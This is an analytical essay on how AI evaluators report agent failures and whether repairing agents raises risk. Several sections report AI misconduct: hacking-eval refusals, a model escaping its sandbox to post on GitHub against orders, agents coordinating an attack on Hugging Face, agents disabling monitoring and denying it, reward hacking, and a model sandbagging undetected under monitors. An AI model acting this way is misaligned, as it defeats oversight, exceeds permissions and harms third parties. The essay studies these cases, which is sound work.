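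Readers have to take other parts on trust. OpenAI assured METR that nobody had suppressed the model's relevant abilities and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR published a summary of these assurances but hadn't verified them. METR's 20-hour upper limit also depends partly on information that OpenAI shared in confidence. METR doesn't name the seven tasks it judged faulty, so outsiders can't check whether they were.

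Evaluators can disclose a good deal about an agent's failure at a cyberattack without describing the attack. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study from UK AISI's work on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Agents' performance rose with the logarithm of their token limit, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain. Suppose an agent completes 20% of an exercise with one million tokens and gains 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase. With 100 million tokens, it would complete 50%. Readers who know the score but not the token limit can't tell whether the agent lacked the ability or the evaluator gave it too few tokens. Reporting the limit doesn't help an attacker with the steps of the attack.

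### What pass rates hid

UK AISI usually reports an agent's pass rate, the share of tasks it completes. It also began reading transcripts because a pass rate doesn't show how the agent worked, whether bugs made a task impossible, or whether a little more work on the scaffold would have raised the score. Two models with the same pass rate may also differ in safety, for example if one is more likely to misreport its progress.

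In a 2025 study, UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which made ten attempts at 71 hacking challenges. The scores looked orderly. Newer models solved more challenges, and the newest from each of two developers solved 55% at least once. The transcripts were less orderly:

- **Open refusal.** One model, labelled B4, didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In these it mostly repeated that it couldn't comply, often by typing the refusal into the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.
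- **Giving up politely.** Three older models started work but later declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or said goodbye.
- **Unused reasoning.** Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the evaluators had set it to "high".

The institute said it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve challenges it hadn't attempted. It didn't fix the refusals and rerun the tests, so nobody knows how much B4's score would have risen.

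How much refusals lower a score depends on where they fall. Suppose a model solves any challenge 40% of the time when it tries, but refuses 30% of its attempts. If the refusals are spread evenly, it succeeds on 28% of all attempts, and its chance of solving a given challenge at least once in ten is

1 − (1 − 0.28)¹⁰ = 96%

If a model refuses 30% of its attempts and the refusals are spread across the challenges, they barely lower the share of challenges it solves, which would be 99% without refusals. If it instead refuses every attempt at 30% of the challenges, it solves only about 70% of them. Readers therefore need to know how the refusals are distributed among the challenges as well as the overall refusal rate.

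The institute withheld its tasks, its exact system prompt and the models' names. Keeping the tasks and the prompt private protects later tests. Withholding the names hinders sceptics more, because they can't compare B4's refusals with whatever its developer claimed about its hacking ability.

Reading transcripts by machine is fairly cheap. UK AISI paid about £30 to have a language model search 90 long transcripts for one type of statement. At that price, searching all 6,390 transcripts would cost around £2,100. But the institute only spot-checked the model's results, and it recommends a proper statistical check.

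*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method that UK AISI and several other organisations later developed from this experience. In its worked example, a model had scored unexpectedly low on hacking tasks, and in some transcripts it called steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals because models phrase them differently. The researchers therefore had a language model sort whole transcripts into four classes, from no refusal to refusal throughout. They advise checking a sample of the transcripts that the language model did not flag, because otherwise nobody would notice what it missed.

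### Missing reasons

Company reports on dangerous capabilities have drawn sharper criticism than reports by METR or UK AISI. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman lists what three companies each leave out of their reports.

The most damaging omission is the result that would change the company's conclusion. OpenAI said its models weren't dangerously good at hacking because they couldn't do well enough on professional-level challenges. One of its systems, Deep Research, solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would have been too high. Google DeepMind's hacking scores looked low enough to support its claim, but the company also gave no threshold. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its biology tests but didn't explain most of them or say which tests its decision depended on.

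Reports also leave unclear how hard the company tried to get the best performance from its model. On part of a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model, and the gap between its score and Anthropic's for that model was ten times the improvement Anthropic reported from 3.6 to 3.7. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* also questions whether Anthropic tried hard enough to support its claim to have shown that Sonnet 3.7 couldn't do software tasks lasting two to eight hours.

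Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. DeepMind first scored a model at about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then at about 0.72 after allowing several attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, because a developer can probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Such a model has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries, but it would look weak in a report based on one try.

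*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* confirms much of this complaint more systematically. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a published checklist of 23 criteria. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one company for at least one test, and another eight were partly met. No company met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how it elicited the model's abilities, and stating what would prove its conclusion wrong.

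One of their examples shows how a missing detail can mislead readers. On a virology test, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which a model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The companies have given partial answers. Anthropic noted that its RE-Bench scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but, according to Stein-Perlman, didn't explain why. DeepMind's recalculated score addresses one criticism directly. Reed and colleagues sent their findings to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising them. More recently, Anthropic replied in its Mythos Preview card that its judgement is hard to show in public, and it redacted parts of the examples it printed.

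A reader of Stein-Perlman's post defended high thresholds better than the companies had. The reader argued that these tests don't require a model to remember much or keep learning, so a model could beat experts on them and still be of little use in a real attack. That may be right, but companies that hold this view could explain it in a paragraph.

Criticism has since extended from tests of ability to assessments of whether models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an argument that companies' alignment assessments are also less reliable than system cards suggest, partly because models may recognise the tests.

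### What the proposed standards ask about failures

The checklist that Reed and colleagues used comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. None of the 28 criteria covers why a model failed. The omission is reasonable for a knowledge test, where a wrong answer usually means the model didn't know the answer, but a safety case built on agent failures needs to explain why they happened.

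Proposals written for agents ask for more:

- UK AISI wants evaluators to report what they did to check their results for bugs and hidden problems, and readers to expect it.
- CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, encourages evaluators to describe how they reviewed their transcripts.
- *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends printing typical failed runs, each with a short label for the root cause. Evaluators would first remove anything that could enable immediate misuse.
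- Kirgis and colleagues propose a public register of known faults in each benchmark, so that evaluators don't have to rediscover them.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the most specific list, which draws on a survey of 102 evaluations. In 79 of them, evaluators counted running out of budget as an ordinary failure. In 58, they had no separate category for an agent that stopped safely or asked a person for help. In 90, they didn't say whether the agent knew its budget. They released full step-by-step records for only 20.

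These distinctions can change what a failure rate means. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 dangerous tasks. If it ran out of budget on 30 of those and stopped to ask permission on 10, only the other 20 might reflect a real limit on its ability. As a compromise for evaluators who won't release every step, the paper suggests publishing counts of what happened on each attempt.

Government guidance is less specific about agents. CAISI's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, opened for comment in January 2026, describes voluntary practices for evaluating both language models and agents. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes, left agent evaluations out of its best-practice document because they raise extra problems, such as how to design the scaffold.

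In a separate post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network recommends openness by default. Evaluators would describe their methods, the exact system they tested, the uncertainty in the results and their own conflicts of interest. They would withhold dangerous data, attack methods and a large part of any test that developers might train on. Like the Frontier Model Forum, the network would give different amounts of detail to the public, trusted bodies and the developer. The post doesn't mention the risk that explaining a failure helps other developers build more capable agents.

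### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main reporting duties on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

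The company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law doesn't require the company to publish transcripts, count failures or explain them. An account of how a company's agent fails on internal research could probably qualify as a trade secret.

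New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further by requiring developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act takes effect in January 2027.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring transcripts. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report covers how they ran and scored their tests and how they elicited the model's abilities. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which for an agent can mean transcripts.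 The AI Office can ask for more.

The public receives much less. Companies publish a summary if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Random selection prevents a company from choosing its most convincing failures. Five transcripts are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If 30% of runs contain a refusal, as with B4, five random transcripts have an 83% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.7⁵). For a bug that affects 5% of runs, the chance is only 23%. The AI Office would need 59 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing that bug.

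### From a score to a claim of inability

A claim that an agent can't do something combines several smaller claims, and readers can check more of them as evaluators release more.

| Level of disclosure | What a reader can check | What the reader still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether later events contradict it | Everything else |
| Scores, with budgets, attempts and a threshold | Whether the result was really below the danger line | That the evaluator tried hard enough |
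| Category counts, with the rules for labelling | Whether the conclusion survives if every doubtful failure counts as a success | That the labels are right |
| Described examples | Whether those particular failures look easy to fix | That the examples are typical |
| Full transcripts with the scaffold | Labels, refusals, bugs and missed warnings | That the tasks represent the danger, that no better scaffold exists and that the model wasn't failing on purpose |

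Companies could improve most at the second level, by publishing thresholds, budgets and numbers of attempts. These details take only a few lines and give an engineer almost nothing to use. Publishing them could address much of Stein-Perlman's complaint without releasing any transcripts.

An outside reviewer can do part of the checking that the last level allows. The STREAM checklist already reflects this idea. When a company withheld details because they were sensitive, Reed and colleagues still counted them as reported if a third party had vouched for them. A reviewer with the transcripts and scaffold can find mislabelled failures, refusals and broken tools as well as the public could, and often faster.

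The public then has to judge the reviewer instead of the evidence. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit information needed to do this, including the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. Readers would also want to know who chose the transcripts, how many the reviewer read, and whether the company could have blocked an unfavourable conclusion, as OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's.

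A private review is also weaker at finding problems nobody has thought to look for. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages included a folder name containing the word "benchmark", which could reveal to models that they were being tested. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing such a flaw, one reviewer misses it 40% of the time, but three working independently all miss it only about 6% of the time. A company could come close to that by giving several unconnected reviewers access. The reviewers would also need to be able to return to the transcripts later, since they can't check before release for a flaw that researchers learn about the following year.

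## Whether repairing agents sooner raises or lowers risk

Helping developers repair their agents counts against publication only if having better agents sooner makes the world worse off. Christiano doubted that it does, arguing in 2023 that agents that work through readable steps are an unusually safe kind of AI and might become about as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared.

### What developers built instead

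Christiano was thinking of programs like AutoGPT, an early agent that repeatedly prompted an ordinary language model. Companies have since moved towards training agents end to end, using reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, citing Fortune, explains that the gains from feeding models more human text had begun to shrink, so laboratories put more effort into rewarding models for results. They now run tens of thousands of these training exercises at once and depend on other AI models to set them up and monitor them.

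Christiano had largely excluded systems trained this way, so the change doesn't refute him, but his argument now describes few of the leading agents.

His guess about reward hacking has been less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for it, while in September 2026 Anthropic still judged that its best model couldn't replace its research staff. If a model has to be able to replace research staff to count as useful, serious reward hacking came first, although someone with a lower bar could say the two arrived at about the same time.

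Investigators still rely on agents' written reasoning to work out what went wrong, but it is getting harder to use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and puts less incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. Astra also uses "looped Transformers", a design that passes information through the same layers of the network several times before writing anything. Fortune (2026) spoke to safety experts who worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

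The same OpenAI overview calls Astra better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But if the flags depend on reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less will be flagged less often. METR anticipated this problem in its review of GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught it, and warned that much cleaner behaviour in a later model could be more worrying.

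Christiano also expected systems to become safer when people split a job into parts. Anthropic has found that teams of agents produce solutions that are more effective but less aligned than those of single agents.

### Agents that no longer give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contains the most direct evidence that repair can add risk. It describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they hit a limit of their sandbox, the isolated computer in which an agent works. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way out of the sandbox.

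In one test it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for code. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that blocked its access to the site, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but six successive record entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7.

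In the earlier models, stopping early protected the sandbox, but most codebooks would record it as premature termination, and an engineer would try to repair it. If each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1% chance of success, an agent that tries 200 times has an 87% chance of getting through (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents break into practice software to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describe what happened. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

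The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some that were stuck on their tasks found a shared internal service where they could leave each other messages. Agents also reached the internet. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 agents joined an attack on the dataset host Hugging Face. They ran commands on its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

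Impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had found a general way to produce the hidden text within four hours. But they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check how they got the text. OpenAI's version made no such check, so days of further work, including the attack, could not have improved their scores.

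Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part anyway. Some refused. One stopped to consider whether it had permission, then resumed when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Christiano had expected language models to avoid plans that people would reject, but most of these agents took part in one.

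These agents had many of the abilities that failure taxonomies list as missing. They kept notes outside their own memory, rebuilt the message board after OpenAI wiped it, and divided long projects among themselves. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability, even a long-lived one, probably couldn't have reached several of their milestones. But the agents also duplicated work, blocked each other's jobs and crashed their own runs, so they were far from reliable.

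Besides persistence, OpenAI blames reward hacking, unauthorised communication and the agents' readiness to adopt goals from one another. It found that cheating by probing hidden files and systems had increased during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it. The model's behaviour also depended on its setup. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public product's scaffold and instructions.

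No one was reading the agents' reasoning at the time, either. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this was one of several warning signs the company missed or failed to act on. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, eight days after the attack began.

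The independent check covers only part of this account. OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days on its premises and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the link between training and the attack rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

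### Accidents

Unreliable agents also do damage. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents from October. In one, an agent doing a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team because it applied an earlier instruction, not to send messages during a search, too broadly. In the other, an agent removed a monitoring tool so that a program would match a reference version, then denied it. OpenAI suggests that this may be "benign" over-persistence. The first incident looks equally like a misread instruction, one of the most common entries in the taxonomies, and an agent that understood what the instruction covered would have left the alerts on.

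Poor error recovery can be dangerous too. When its commands froze, OpenAI's long-running model tried to kill every process on the machine that it had permission to kill. The kill command timed out before it ran.

These cases suggest that some repairs make agents safer, and Astra fits that pattern. It is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found it significantly less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. But OpenAI had also trained Astra to respect such limits, so its greater general ability may explain little of the difference.

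### Automated safety research

Better agents could also speed up work on safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this with agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, reward hacking, concealing uncertainty and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. The agents had to train each fault out of a small open model:

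1. Four agents survey the published research.
2. Five others work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a training method and writes it up before seeing any result.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the result on three to five tests. The agents share their findings on a forum and start again.

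The score for each test is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covers:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage across the tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues threw out methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

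The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, so about three quarters of the gap remained for the fault they reduced least.

Anthropic also compares the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, the figure is 85% for the agents' best method and 20% for the average human proposal, but the agents' lead over the best human proposal was only 20%. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

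In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training. A weaker model may therefore be able to help align a stronger one, at least on faults that people already know how to measure.

The study covers only such faults and doesn't test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope that chance would raise the score. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only in work lasting days, and the July attack was a fault of this kind. Each experiment on such work is slow, and they fear that alignment will improve more slowly than capability.

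The procedure isn't limited to safety research, either. Given a coding test as the target, the same agents would look for ways to train a better coding model. If they speed up safety and capabilities research equally, safety research won't catch up with capabilities research. The agents' skills also overlap with those of the July agents: in a single trial without the shared forum, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23% to 17%.

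### Reach and care

Developers can choose which repairs to make first. Some mainly help the agent get further through any task, including one it shouldn't be doing, while others mainly make it more likely to notice a problem, report it or stop.

| Failure | What the repaired agent does | Mainly adds | Effect on a forbidden task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a failed action | Tries another approach | Reach | Finds a way round the barrier |
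| Stopping too early | Carries on | Reach | Has more time to succeed |
| Planning badly | Organises long jobs | Reach | Can manage a larger operation |
| Forgetting over a long run | Keeps and uses what it learned | Reach | Builds on earlier break-ins |
| Inventing a restriction | Acts where it has permission | Reach | None, unless it also starts to doubt real limits |
| Not checking the result | Tests its work | Care | Makes fewer mistakes |
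| Stating guesses as facts | Reports uncertainty | Care | May reveal the problem to the user |
| Pressing on when a task is impossible or out of scope | Stops or asks | Care | Ends it |

Checking counts only loosely as care, since it helps an attacker as much as anyone else. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's review told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. It worked carefully but ignored the limits of its task. Of these repairs, getting the agent to stop or ask would have made the most difference in July.

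OpenAI is now training agents with graders that reward them for recognising a broken task, requesting clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic's models have also caused security incidents. Its checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, so it has added a test that cannot be solved by permitted means.

Financiarul reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that the July test gave the same failing mark to an agent that admitted defeat and to one caught cheating. Suppose a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0, and cheating escapes notice with probability q. Cheating earns q on average and honestly admitting defeat earns 0, so cheating scores higher on average whenever q is above 0. If an honest stop earns a credit of s, cheating scores higher on average only when q is greater than s.

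That credit also makes stopping the better choice for an agent whose chance p of solving the task honestly is below s. With s at 0.2, the agent would abandon tasks that it could solve one time in seven, and premature termination would return. A developer could give the credit only for impossible tasks, but it would have to know which ones they are.

Memory is hard to classify because it can add reach, by preserving an agent's discoveries, or care, by preserving its permissions. The table puts it under reach, and the July message board, which served the agents as a shared memory, supports that. But OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training one to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures for this repair and doesn't report whether it also improved the model's memory for other things. Remembering a limit also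 isn't enough to make an agent respect it, since many of the July agents knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it anyway.

### The overhang, three years on

Christiano's overhang argument is that early progress on agents uses up easy improvements and so slows later progress. It depended on agents being neglected, which they no longer are. Progress has sped up since 2024 on METR's measure of the length of tasks agents can complete, but growing investment could have caused that even if early work used up easy improvements. Nobody can observe how agents would have developed without that early work.

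The July attack resembles the sudden jump he feared. The same models achieved far more once they could pool their work, through an arrangement nobody had planned. This is a reason to study how agents behave in groups before such groups form by accident, but a weaker reason to make the groups more effective.

His claim that later days are worth more has the best support. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, moved staff to safety work and held back its largest planned training run. Platformer describes a new debate about whether lawmakers should work faster on ways to pace AI development. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training reached the internet in September, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began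 investigating three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July records through its new system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach, though the company had improved its monitors with hindsight.

Extra time with dangerous systems reduces risk only if somebody examines them and passes on what they find. People did much of this work only after an accident. OpenAI had agents of this kind to study in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the first security incident in July didn't know what the message board meant.
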